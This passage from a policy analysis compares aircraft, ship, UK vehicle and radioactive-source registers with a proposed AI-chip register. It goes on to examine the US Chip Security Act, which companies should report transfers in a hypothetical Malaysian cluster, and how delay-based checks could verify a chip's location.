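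| UK vehicles | The keeper | The previous keeper | At once |
| US radioactive sources | The licensed possessor | Both the sender and the receiver | The end of the next business day |

### US aircraft: the owner registers, and some leases name the operator

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) registers about 300,000 civil aircraft. To register an aircraft, an owner sends in a form, proof of ownership such as a bill of sale, and $5. According to the US Government Accountability Office's audit *FAA Aircraft Registry* (2020), the register is not intended to include operators, although some other countries register the operator instead of the owner.

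The FAA registers an aircraft to whoever appears from the paperwork to be its owner, but under US law the registration doesn't prove ownership if the parties dispute it. The FAA's files do link a lender's claim to a particular aircraft, while lien filings on chips generally don't link the claim to a particular chip.

Leases of large aircraft, those over 12,500 pounds (5.7 tonnes) at takeoff, give the FAA more information. eCFR's *Truth-in-leasing clause requirement in leases and conditional sales contracts*, the online text of the federal rule, sets out the procedure:

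1. The lease must end with a clause in large print that names the person responsible for operational control. In aviation, this means authority over starting, conducting and ending a flight. That person signs the clause.
2. The lessee mails a copy of the lease to the FAA within 24 hours. If the lessee isn't a US citizen, the registered owner does this.
3. The operator keeps another copy in the aircraft.
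4. At least 48 hours before the first flight under the lease, the lessee or owner tells the local FAA office where and when the aircraft will depart. An inspector therefore has time to meet it.

Most leases to or from airlines are exempt, presumably because the FAA already certifies and inspects airlines. The FAA keeps its copies of leases confidential, so the public can look up an aircraft's owner but not the operator named in its lease.

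According to an FAA circular, some aircraft owners used "devious leases" to avoid the rules for commercial operators. These leases gave the customer control of the flights on paper, though the owner kept it in practice. The FAA (2020) therefore tells its inspectors that the agency decides for itself who has operational control, regardless of the lease's terms.

### When the registered owner is a trustee

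A foreigner who can't register an aircraft in the United States can transfer title to an American trustee and keep using the aircraft. The trustee becomes the legal owner and registers the aircraft, but usually has nothing to do with flying it. F, the finance vehicle in the Malaysian example, has a similar relationship to its chips.

These trusts left large gaps in the register. *FAA's Civil Aviation Registry Lacks Information Needed for Aviation Safety and Security* (Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General, 2013) checked a random sample of 68 registrations and found 37 incomplete. It estimated that records for about 5,600, or 54%, of the aircraft in trusts for non-US citizens lacked important information, such as who had set up the trust or who operated the aircraft. As a result, the FAA couldn't answer foreign authorities' questions after some accidents.

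GAO later estimated only about 3,300 such trusts, out of 11,364 aircraft trusts of all kinds. The two offices may have counted different things, so the share of incomplete files is probably more informative than the total.

The FAA responded with its *Notice of Policy Clarification for the Registration of Aircraft* (2013), which confirmed that a trustee has the same duties as any other owner and can't pass them to the operator by contract. The FAA expects a trustee to be able to identify the operator and the aircraft's usual base within two business days of a request, and to provide details of particular flights and crews within five. These deadlines are guidelines, and missing one doesn't automatically lead to a penalty.

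Industry groups objected that the operator often has this information and that the FAA could ask the operator directly. The FAA agreed to do so in most cases involving airlines, which are easy to find, but kept the owner responsible as well. Keeping the owner responsible makes sense because the FAA most needs the owner's help when it doesn't know who the operator is.

Operators who rely on a trustee also risk losing the use of their aircraft because of a problem with the trustee, even if they followed every rule themselves. In January 2026 the FAA (2026) told Southern Aircraft Consultancy, a trustee company, that all its registrations were invalid because it had not met the citizenship requirements when it applied. The decision grounded about 800 aircraft according to AIN's *FAA Grounds 800 Aircraft Due to Invalid Registrations under Trustee SACI* (2026), or more than 700 according to AVweb's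 *FAA Action Grounds Hundreds of N-Registered Aircraft*. The company disputes the decision.

### False information in the aircraft register

GAO found that the FAA generally accepted what applicants told it. One application listed members of the company that supposedly owned the aircraft, using a stolen identity for one and "John Doe" for another. The FAA accepted it, and the aircraft stayed on the register for about a year.

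In another case, an aircraft broker forged signatures on registration papers and pledged to a bank 22 aircraft he didn't own. He used the FAA's certificates to support his application for a $3 million loan. One of the real owners told investigators that he couldn't fly his aircraft for two years. A register whose entries nobody checks can therefore be worse than no register, because a bank may trust an official certificate more than the broker's word.

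Since 2010, owners have also had to renew their registrations, at first every three years. FAA officials told GAO that renewal improved the data by prompting people to report sales, exports and scrapping that they had forgotten to declare. Congress has since told the FAA to extend the period to seven years for noncommercial general aviation, which would leave errors in the register for longer.

The FAA has been slow to make other fixes. By April 2024 it had carried out three of GAO's 15 recommendations, according to GAO's *Aircraft Registrations* (2024). GAO's *Aviation* (2020), a web page that tracks the recommendations, lists a fourth as complete because the FAA has put its registration files into a format that investigators can analyse. The FAA has introduced an online system that checks applicants' identities, but as of March 2023 it did not permanently save most of the personal data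 they submitted.

The Treasury is no longer much help in finding out who ultimately owns an American company that owns an aircraft. Ryan (2026) reports in *Treasury Ends Reporting Requirement For U.S. Aircraft LLCs* that, under a final rule, domestic companies no longer have to give the Treasury this information. In 2018, limited liability companies were the registered owners of more than 54,000 aircraft.

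### Ships: owner, charterer and manager on one record

SOLAS, the main international convention on ship safety, requires many ships to carry a Continuous Synopsis Record. According to the Danish Maritime Authority, the rule has applied since July 2004 to ships on international voyages if they are passenger ships or cargo ships of at least 500 gross tonnage.

The international form in Panama Ship Registry's *Continuous Synopsis Record (CSR)* (2026) has separate lines for the registered owner, any registered bareboat charterer and the company that manages the ship's safety. Barbados Maritime Ship Registry's *Continuous Synopsis Records* (2025) defines that company as whoever has taken over responsibility for operating the ship. It can be the owner, the charterer or a separate manager.

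Suppose a bank's subsidiary owns a tanker and leases it to an oil trader on a bareboat charter, and the trader hires a specialist firm to run it. All three names go on the record, and nobody filling in the form has to decide which is the "real" holder. If the trader later runs the tanker itself, the trader's name appears on two lines.

When a name changes, the managing company or the master fills in an amendment and informs the flag state, the country where the ship is registered. The flag state then issues a new numbered document, and the old ones stay in the file. The Panama Ship Registry (2023) requires the whole file to stay aboard even when the ship is sold or moves to another country's register. A buyer therefore gets the ship's history, whereas earlier holders of a used chip may have destroyed their export records before it is sold.

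Shorter charters don't appear on the form. If an oil company hires a tanker and its crew for six months, the owner and manager stay the same, so nobody amends the record. SOLAS separately requires the managing company to tell the master who decides how the ship is employed and who the parties to any charter are. Inspectors can ask for this information when the ship is in port.

A name alone may not identify a company, since companies can have similar names or change them. The U.S. Coast Guard describes a scheme, mandatory since 2009, that gives each registered owner and managing company a permanent number, partly to prevent fraud. An inspector can use the number to find a company's other ships, but it doesn't identify the people behind the company. Someone who wants to hide can set up a new company, with a new number, for each ship.

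Ship operators have a strong incentive to keep the record current, because inspectors can check it in foreign ports. AMSA's *Application for Continuous Synopsis Record* (2024), an Australian government form, warns that out-of-date information can lead to detention, and a day in port can cost far more than the paperwork. However, there seems to be no public audit like those of the aircraft register, so it is hard to tell how many records are wrong.

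### UK vehicles: the keeper, who may not be the owner

The UK's Driver and Vehicle Licensing Agency (DVLA) registers a vehicle's keeper, whom *The Road Vehicles (Registration and Licensing) Regulations 2002* define as "the person by whom that vehicle is kept". *Registering as a car's keeper doesn't automatically mean you don't own it*, by the fact-checking organisation Full Fact, explains that registration should be in the name of the regular user and that the registration document, the V5C, doesn't prove ownership.

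Someone who buys a car on credit can be its registered keeper from the first day, even if the lender owns it until the last payment. Practice varies more with long leases. A leasing company often registers itself as the keeper because this makes it easier to manage tax on a large fleet, even though its customer drives the car every day. The register therefore shows whom the authorities should contact more reliably than it shows who has the car.

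When the keeper changes, the old keeper gives part of the V5C to the new one and notifies the DVLA. The *Road Vehicles (Registration and Licensing) (Amendment) Regulations 2003* added the word "forthwith" to one of these duties rather than a deadline in days. A finance company that repossesses a car counts as a vehicle trader, like a dealer or an auctioneer, and follows a separate procedure.

Keepers have a financial reason to report a sale. If a vehicle's tax lapses, the registered keeper can be charged £80, or £40 if they pay within 28 days. A seller who forgets to notify the DVLA may receive this charge, along with the new driver's speeding notices.

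The DVLA's vehicle register doesn't record drivers. If a camera photographs a speeding car, the police ask the registered keeper who was driving, and the keeper normally has 28 days to answer. A hire company can look up the rental agreement and name its customer. The DVLA therefore doesn't need to record millions of short rentals, as long as hire companies keep good records.

### Radioactive sources: both sides report

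Hospitals and industrial companies use sealed capsules of radioactive material to treat cancer, sterilise equipment and inspect welds. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) created the National Source Tracking System for the most dangerous capsules, called Category 1 and Category 2 sources. The NRC (2006) required manufacturers to give each source a unique serial number and licensees to report their initial inventory.

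eCFR's *Reports of transactions involving nationally tracked sources* requires a licensee to report when it makes, transfers, receives, dismantles or disposes of a source. The sender's report includes the recipient's licence number, the shipping date and the expected arrival date. The recipient reports separately when the source arrives. If the expected date passes and only the sender has reported, the NRC has reason to ask where the source is.

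Licensees must correct an error within five business days of discovering it. Every January they also compare the system's data with the sources they have, resolve any differences and confirm the result by the end of the month. Aircraft owners can go years between confirmations.

The rule doesn't mention title or leases. If a manufacturer leases a source to a hospital, both report the transfer because the source moves to the hospital. If the hospital buys the source and later sells it to a finance company and leases it back, neither the hospital nor the finance company reports the sale, because the source stays at the hospital.

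Licensees were due to begin reporting to the system in November 2007, but the NRC (2007) postponed the date to 31 January 2009. The system does not track sources below Category 2. In 2016 GAO reported that its investigators had used a fake company to get a real licence and had then arranged to buy two of these smaller sources from different suppliers, which together would have reached the Category 2 level.

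### What makes each register change

| Event | US aircraft | Ships | UK vehicles | US radioactive sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The owner sells the item and leases it back | New registration | New owner on the record | No change if the keeper stays the same | No report |
| A different company takes it on a long lease | The FAA gets the lease if the aircraft is large and no exemption applies | New charterer, manager or both | New keeper, unless the leasing company remains the keeper | Both companies report |
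| The same operator moves it to another site | No change | No change | No change, unless the keeper's address changes | No report under the tracking rule |
| A customer hires it for a day | The same as a long lease | No change if the owner's crew stays | No change | Both companies report if the customer takes possession |

Of the four registers, only the aircraft register is built around title alone. This works well for a buyer or lender who wants to know whom to deal with, but after a sale-leaseback the FAA may have a new name on file and know less about the aircraft than before. The vehicle and radioactive-source registers instead track whoever has the item, so they can miss a sale completely.

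Listing several names, as the ship record does, avoids this choice but requires more updates. A single name is easier to maintain, but the authorities then need that person to know about the others. The FAA tries to ensure this with its two-day guideline for trustees.

None of the registers routinely tracks an item from site to site. A ship's location is easy to get elsewhere, and a radioactive-materials licence normally limits where its holder can use a source. The FAA can ask an aircraft's owner where the operator keeps it.

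The registers also differ in who bears the consequences when an entry is out of date. The DVLA's charges fall on the person named, who can usually avoid them by reporting a sale. For ships, South Africa's *Merchant Shipping (Continuous Synopsis Record) Regulations, 2004* make the managing company and the master responsible for maintaining the record, and both should know who runs the ship. A US aircraft trustee can be responsible for information it has to get from someone else, which is fair only if its contract with the operator gives it a right to that information.

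### Where the comparison with chips fails

The DVLA keeps records on more than 40 million vehicles, while Epoch AI's figures imply a world total of AI chips equivalent to roughly 20 million H100s. The number of chips is therefore a weaker objection to a register than it may seem.

Size is a bigger problem. Aircraft and cars display their registration numbers on the outside, but a GPU is hidden inside a server, and a technician can replace it without changing the server's appearance.

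Vehicles, ships and aircraft also move through public places, where people outside the register check them. A traffic camera reads a number plate, a port inspector asks for a ship's papers, and an airport records a landing. These checks expose many errors that the register's staff would miss. A chip, by contrast, may spend its working life in one private building, where the only people who see it work for the host or the operator.

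An AI chip's user may be in another country, so knowing who has the chip doesn't tell the authorities who could misuse it. A pilot, by contrast, has to be in the aircraft or at its controls, and a hospital has to have a radioactive source in the room to treat a patient with it. If the authorities know who has the source, they know who could misuse it.

Cars also change users by the hour, and the DVLA handles this by asking the keeper afterwards who was driving. The police know which car to ask about because someone saw the offence, but nobody outside a data center sees a prohibited training run. An official might therefore never think to ask the operator for that day's logs.

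Finally, these registers have legal powers that a chip register would lack in most countries. It is illegal to fly an unregistered aircraft or possess a dangerous radioactive source without a licence, but a company generally needs no permission to own or run a lawfully acquired chip. An international treaty, the Chicago Convention, also requires governments to share information about aircraft ownership, so the United States has to answer if Malaysia asks who owns a particular US-registered aircraft. Malaysia's trade minister had no comparable right when he asked Washington who was importing Nvidia's chips.

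## Choosing who reports a transfer

A government that sets up a chip register has to decide which company will report each change. For the cluster in Malaysia, it could choose the company that owns the chips (F), the one that houses them (H), the one that runs them (N), or the distributor that first shipped them there. Each would learn of some events and miss others.

### Whom the researchers' proposals would bind

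The table applies four of the researchers' proposals to the Malaysian cluster, where several companies share the roles.

| Proposal | Who has the duty | In the Malaysian example |
|---|---|---|
| Shavit (2023) | The data-center operator, which is also the buyer | N, but only until it sells the chips to F |
| Sastry and colleagues (2024) | Producers, sellers and resellers | Nvidia, the server maker and the distributor, then N when it sells to F |
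| *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) | "AI chip owners / data center operators" | F, N or H |
| *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) | The latest holder in the chain | F, N or H, depending on what "holder" means |

Sastry and colleagues presumably mean resellers of hardware, so R, which rents out computing time, would not have to report. Their rule suits event 1, in which N sells the chips. It would probably miss the other five events, because none of them has to involve a sale.

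### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, would require exported AI chips to have a way to check whether they have been diverted. Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced it in the House in May 2025. Reuters had earlier reported that Bill Foster, a Democrat, planned a bill to track chips and stop unlicensed ones from starting up. Foster co-sponsored Huizenga's bill, which keeps the tracking but doesn't direct officials to require a kill switch.

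The 2025 versions give the reporting duty to whoever received the export licence. Under the original text, which congress.wiki reproduces, anyone with a licence or other authorisation to export, reexport or transfer a chip would have to report promptly to BIS if they obtained "credible information" of a problem. The House Rules Committee's *Chip Security Act* (2025), a July draft, lists the problems that would count: the chip is somewhere other than the place in the licence application, or someone has diverted it to a different user or tampered with it.

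This would work poorly for N's cluster. H100s did not in practice need a licence for Malaysia before 19 November 2026, so if the distributor delivered them before then, there may be no licence holder to report. Even a distributor with a licence might have had no contact with N since the delivery. The drafts would require it to report what it learned, but not to seek out information.

The drafters also seem to have been unsure what to record. The July draft would let the Commerce Department keep a record of each chip's location and current end user, and make licence holders supply the information. The August version, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (Huizenga, 2025), contains a drafting query in brackets: "What is the record that is required to be maintained?"

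By June 2026 the reporting duty had changed considerably, as Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, shows:

| | 2025 drafts | June 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | The company that received the licence or other authorisation | The Commerce Department would decide |
| What leads to a report | Credible information about a wrong place, a wrong user or tampering | A security check can't confirm that nobody has illegally diverted the chip to China or another listed country |
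| Is the duty certain? | Yes | No, the final rule "may include" it |

Under the June version, reporting doesn't depend on a company becoming suspicious, which is an improvement, but fewer kinds of change are covered. If N moved the chips to another Malaysian host, a licence holder under the 2025 drafts might have to report the new address. Under the June version nobody would, because the chips would not have gone to a listed country. Nobody would have to report a customer logging in from Shanghai either. However, a broken router in H's building could make all 1,024 chips fail a location check at once, so the June version allows a reasonable time for repairs.

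More companies could be required to supply information for the record. The June version covers anyone involved in a chip's "design, manufacture, sale, physical security, oversight, distribution, export, or licensed transfer". H provides physical security, so it would probably be included. N might count as overseeing the chips, although the list doesn't mention running or leasing them. F took part in a sale, but the power concerns chips that someone is exporting or transferring, and a sale-leaseback is neither an export nor a transfer. F would be covered most clearly in event 6, when it leases the chips to a new company.

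**Certification by the operator.** The 2025 drafts of the bill would also let a US-headquartered company or its subsidiary certify periodically that all its chips were accounted for, provided it kept "continuous and sufficiently secure control and operation" of them. N might qualify if it were headquartered in the US, but F and H would not, because neither runs the chips. N's position would be less certain if it had handed 32 whole servers to R for a year.

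The June version also requires the company to control repair and disposal. That is harder for a lessee to promise, because F gets the chips back when the lease ends and decides what happens to them. If two US cloud companies ran identical clusters in Malaysia, only the one that owned its chips might be able to certify them. The June version also accepts certification from foreign companies that the commerce secretary considers reliable, but the control condition mentions only US-headquartered companies and their subsidiaries.

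The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act 42 to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*. Supporters then tried to attach it to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Banks's office, reported that a package of amendments to the Senate's defense bill would include it. On 3 December, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott signalled his support for a group of bills restricting chip sales to China, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

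Shepardson and Freifeld (2026), in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, report that a senior House Republican released the text of the defense bill on 8 December and that the House could vote on it that week. The bill would require the Commerce Department to issue a licence requirement for remote access. It also includes new requirements for businesses to track their chips, but they don't name those businesses. If Congress kept the June version's wording and deadlines, the department would have about a year after the bill became law to decide which businesses had to track chips.

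### Five rules and six events

Four of the rules below give the duty to report a transfer to whichever company has a particular relationship to the chip. The fifth requires every lease to name one company as the chip's custodian of record, and that company must report. If there is no lease, the lease names nobody, or the named company has stopped operating, the title holder must report instead. None of the proposals above includes this rule, though it resembles the US requirement that some aircraft leases name the operator.

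The table shows whether the company with the duty would know about each event. It assumes that F's lease names N as custodian.

| Event | Title holder | Physical holder | Operator | Original exporter | Named custodian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. N sells to F and leases back | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2. N moves the chips to another host | If N asks for consent | Yes, but each host sees only its own half | Yes | No | Yes |
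| 3. N rents a further block to R | If the lease requires consent | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| 4. R signs a customer with a Chinese parent | No | No | If R tells N | No | If R tells N |
| 5. N defaults and the lender steps in | Yes, when the rent stops | Perhaps, if another company starts paying N's bills | Yes, but N may have no staff left to report it | No | F takes over if N has stopped operating |
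| 6. F lets the chips to a new company | Yes | If the new company needs a hosting contract | Yes, the old and new operators each know their part | If someone asks for its export papers | Yes |

A company's knowledge of a transfer is of little use if no government can require the company to report it. Some rules also produce two reports of the same transfer.

| Who has the duty | Who could enforce it | What it misses | What it reports twice |
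|---|---|---|---|
| Title holder | The country where F is registered, which may not be Malaysia | Moves and rentals that N keeps from F | Event 1, if buyer and seller both report |
| Physical holder | Malaysia, where the building is | Most changes that leave the servers in place | Event 2, once by each host |
| Operator | Malaysia, if N has staff or assets there | R's customers, and anything after N collapses | Event 6, and event 3 if R also counts as an operator |
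| Original exporter | The United States, if the exporter is American | Nearly everything after delivery | Little, unless a second company reexported the chips |
| Named custodian | Any country where the custodian must have an office | R's customers, unless R has to identify them | Every handover, on purpose |

Two reports are useful if the register can match them. If H listed the serial numbers of 128 departing servers and the second host reported only that 32 cabinets had arrived, an official might not realise that both reports covered the same chips, and the cluster could appear in the register twice.

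The main reason to choose the exporter is that BIS already has its name and can refuse it further licences. That is a good reason to make the exporter open the first entry, but not to rely on it five years later. F will still be the owner in five years, but if it had the duty to report, it would have to get most of its information from N. F could write a reporting duty into the lease, but then N would do the work and F would forward N's messages.

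N, the operator, learns of the most events, so it is the best choice to report transfers while it is solvent. The named-custodian rule would usually give N the same job. The rule's advantage is that F has to settle in writing who reports before N gets the chips, and has to report transfers itself if it doesn't. The rule also works for unleased chips, because the owner is then the custodian.

F and N might abuse the rule by naming as custodian a company with no staff and no power over the chips. A government could reject any custodian that can't stop a server from leaving or cut off a customer, and hold F liable for choosing one. Officials would have to check who actually makes the decisions as well as what the lease says, as the FAA does when it determines who operates an aircraft.

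None of the five rules reliably catches event 4. Adding R's customers to the register would bring back the problem of hourly entries, so it makes more sense to require the custodian to have a contractual right to R's usage logs. N would then have to use that right before the rental passed the threshold in the November rule.

### Event 6 under the named-custodian rule

Suppose F's lease to N ends on 30 June 2029, and a Malaysian company, P, wants the chips from 1 September. The handover could work as follows:

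1. On 1 May, N sends a handover notice to F and the register. It lists the serial numbers of the 1,024 GPUs, grouped by server, with H's address and N's last day as custodian. P hasn't signed a lease, so the notice gives F as the next custodian.
2. On 30 June, N confirms that it has given up access to the servers, and F confirms that it has taken over. F has no staff in Malaysia, so it pays H's technicians to check the 128 server numbers and switch the machines off. The register now lists F as both owner and custodian, with H still as host.
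3. In July, F signs a lease that names P as custodian, and sends its own handover notice. F also applies for an export licence, because P will be a new end user. F remains custodian until P takes over, even if BIS takes longer than expected.
4. On 1 September, with the licence granted, P gets the passwords and reads the serial number of every GPU. It finds 1,021 of the numbers on F's list and three that are not on it.
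5. P confirms that it has received the 1,021 chips and disputes the other three entries. The register lists P as custodian of the chips it has confirmed and leaves F answerable for the three that are missing.
6. F asks N for an explanation. N produces papers showing that it returned three faulty GPUs to the server maker in 2027 and installed replacements without updating the record. The register corrects the entries, and P confirms the replacements.

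If N alone had reported the handover, nobody would have noticed the error. F missed it too, because F had paid H to check only the outside of the servers. By confirming N's list, F became answerable for chips that were no longer there. F's lawyers would learn to have someone read the GPU numbers before N's last day.

The process requires two notices and four main confirmations over four months. Each can cover the whole cluster, so no one has to file 1,024 separate forms. If P failed to confirm within, say, five business days of taking over, F would remain custodian and the register's operator would ask H whether the servers were still in the building.

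Event 5 is harder because N may collapse without sending a notice. F would become custodian when N stopped operating, but might not have an accurate list of the chips. The lender's step-in agreement could name a replacement custodian in advance and require N to keep an up-to-date copy of the serial numbers with someone else. Even then, the replacement should check the chips before confirming the list.

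### What could check the record

The two companies in a transfer can agree on a false entry, so the register also needs evidence from someone other than those two companies. Hosts' removal logs and lenders' inspection lists would help, if the law let officials see them.

An inspector could count 128 servers quickly, but checking the eight GPUs in each would take much longer and might interrupt customers' work. Shavit's approach of checking randomly chosen chips takes less work. Suppose N has secretly put older GPUs in eight of the servers. An inspector who checks 20 servers at random has about a 75% chance of picking at least one of the eight. Checking 40 raises the chance to about 95%.

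The inspector should choose which servers to check on the day of the audit. The Chip Security Act refers only to "periodic" audits, and Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that a company with enough warning could move incriminating equipment before the auditors arrive. Warning helps a company less if the chips are already missing, because it would have to find others with the right serial numbers. An inspector who read those numbers from the hardware wouldn't have to rely on stickers.

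Audits are also only one of the options in the bill, and the Commerce Department could accept a different one. Of these options, remote location checks have attracted the most attention.

### How a chip can prove roughly where it is

Delay-based location verification is a more secure form of the response-time test that can locate a machine on a GPU marketplace. It has four steps:

1. A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number.
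2. The chip signs the number with a secret key that only it holds and sends it back.
3. The landmark checks the signature and measures the round trip.
4. It converts that time into the farthest distance the chip could be, at about 100 kilometres per millisecond of round trip.

A company can make its chip seem farther away by adding delay, but it can't make the chip seem closer because it can't make the signal travel faster. Without the signature, another computer near the landmark could answer for a chip in China.

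Mainland China and the island of Hainan are more than 1,500 kilometres from Kuala Lumpur. If one of N's chips responded to a landmark in that city in less than 15 milliseconds, it couldn't be in either place. Closer borders are harder to check. Johor is next to Singapore, and moving a chip between two data centers 30 kilometres apart on opposite sides of the border would be a reexport. But the move would change the round-trip time by only about 0.3 milliseconds, which delays in routers and software could easily hide.

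H could improve the check by housing a landmark in its own building. A round trip of 0.2 milliseconds would place the chip within about 20 kilometres of the landmark. That is close enough to tell Kuala Lumpur from Singapore, but not H's building from another host's across town. Someone would also have to check that nobody moved the landmark along with the chips.

### Who runs the check on a leased server

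The check is simplest when one company has every role. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown* reports that Alphabet, Google's parent company, tracks its own AI chips across its data centers. Alphabet can install any software it likes on those machines. F can't because it has no login, and H can't because it has no right to run software on its tenants' servers.

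N can run the check until it rents a server to R as bare metal. R could then remove the software or block its messages. N could periodically restart the server with its own software, but this would interrupt R's customers. R could instead run the check itself and put its customers in virtual machines, where they couldn't interfere with the check, but a dishonest R could still switch it off.

Nvidia could build the check into the GPU's firmware, the permanent software inside the chip, so that R couldn't delete it. The answer would still have to leave the server, either through R's network connection or through the small management computer that N controls. N is therefore the most practical company to take responsibility, under a contract that requires R to let the messages through. If the answers stopped, N could ask H to look at the server, and could cut R off if R had blocked them.

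Nvidia already has software that might supply some of this. In December 2025 it announced Fleet Intelligence, which lets customers monitor chips across their data centers and could indicate which country they are in, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). In the Malaysian example, the customer could be N or R, depending on what N sells.

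Whoever runs a location check learns only where the chip is. If R's customer logs in from Shanghai, the chip still responds from Malaysia, with the same key and the same delay. Its response would also be the same after N sold it to F, after the lender replaced N, and after P took over the lease. The check would be most useful in event 2, but only if N moved the chips far enough.

### Objections and replies

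The chip industry doubts that location checks are ready for use on this scale. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately responded "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America. Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to the magazine's request for comment. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, points to working prototypes on H100s. It adds that the worldwide testing trade associations want can't happen if those associations also oppose deployment. The prototypes are good evidence that the method works, but they don't show that it would work on a server controlled by R.

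Reporting also costs money, though probably not much for a company of N's size. At $2.35 an hour, the one-year contract price for an H100 in March 2026, N's cluster would earn about $21 million a year if fully rented. Employing someone to keep the record, at $100,000 a year, would cost about 0.5% of that revenue. For a company with 64 chips, it would cost nearly 8%, which is a good argument for a minimum size for reporting or a simpler form for small operators.

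A register would contain commercial secrets, such as where N keeps its chips and which reseller rents the most from it. It would also help thieves find buildings full of expensive hardware. The register could show each company only its own entries and show the whole chain only to officials. The June version of the bill would have the Commerce Department seek public comment on how companies should share information securely, and propose how its rules would apply in countries with data-privacy or data-localisation laws. These measures would reduce the risk of a leak, but N would still have to trust a government with information it wouldn't give its competitors.

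Security experts might worry more about the chips than the register, because a flaw in the location software could give attackers a way into every data center that uses it. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a draft of the bill as prohibiting features that could weaken cybersecurity. The drafts from July 2025 to June 2026 are less protective, because they don't forbid such features and provide only that the law doesn't direct the Commerce Department to require them. The June version also changed "undermine" to "meaningfully undermine". An operator with an isolated network could avoid the software if the department accepted on-site audits, which the CAIS Action Fund says would protect offline sites.

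Foreign customers may not want American chips that send information to the US government. If a Malaysian bank thought N's servers were doing this, it might choose a provider with Chinese chips. N could explain that the location check sends a signed number and none of the bank's data. The Malaysian government could also keep the register itself. The June version would also have the Commerce Department recommend whether to relax export controls on chips with security mechanisms, which could give customers something in return. But the department would only have to make a recommendation, so N couldn't promise customers that accepting the checks would make chips easier to get.
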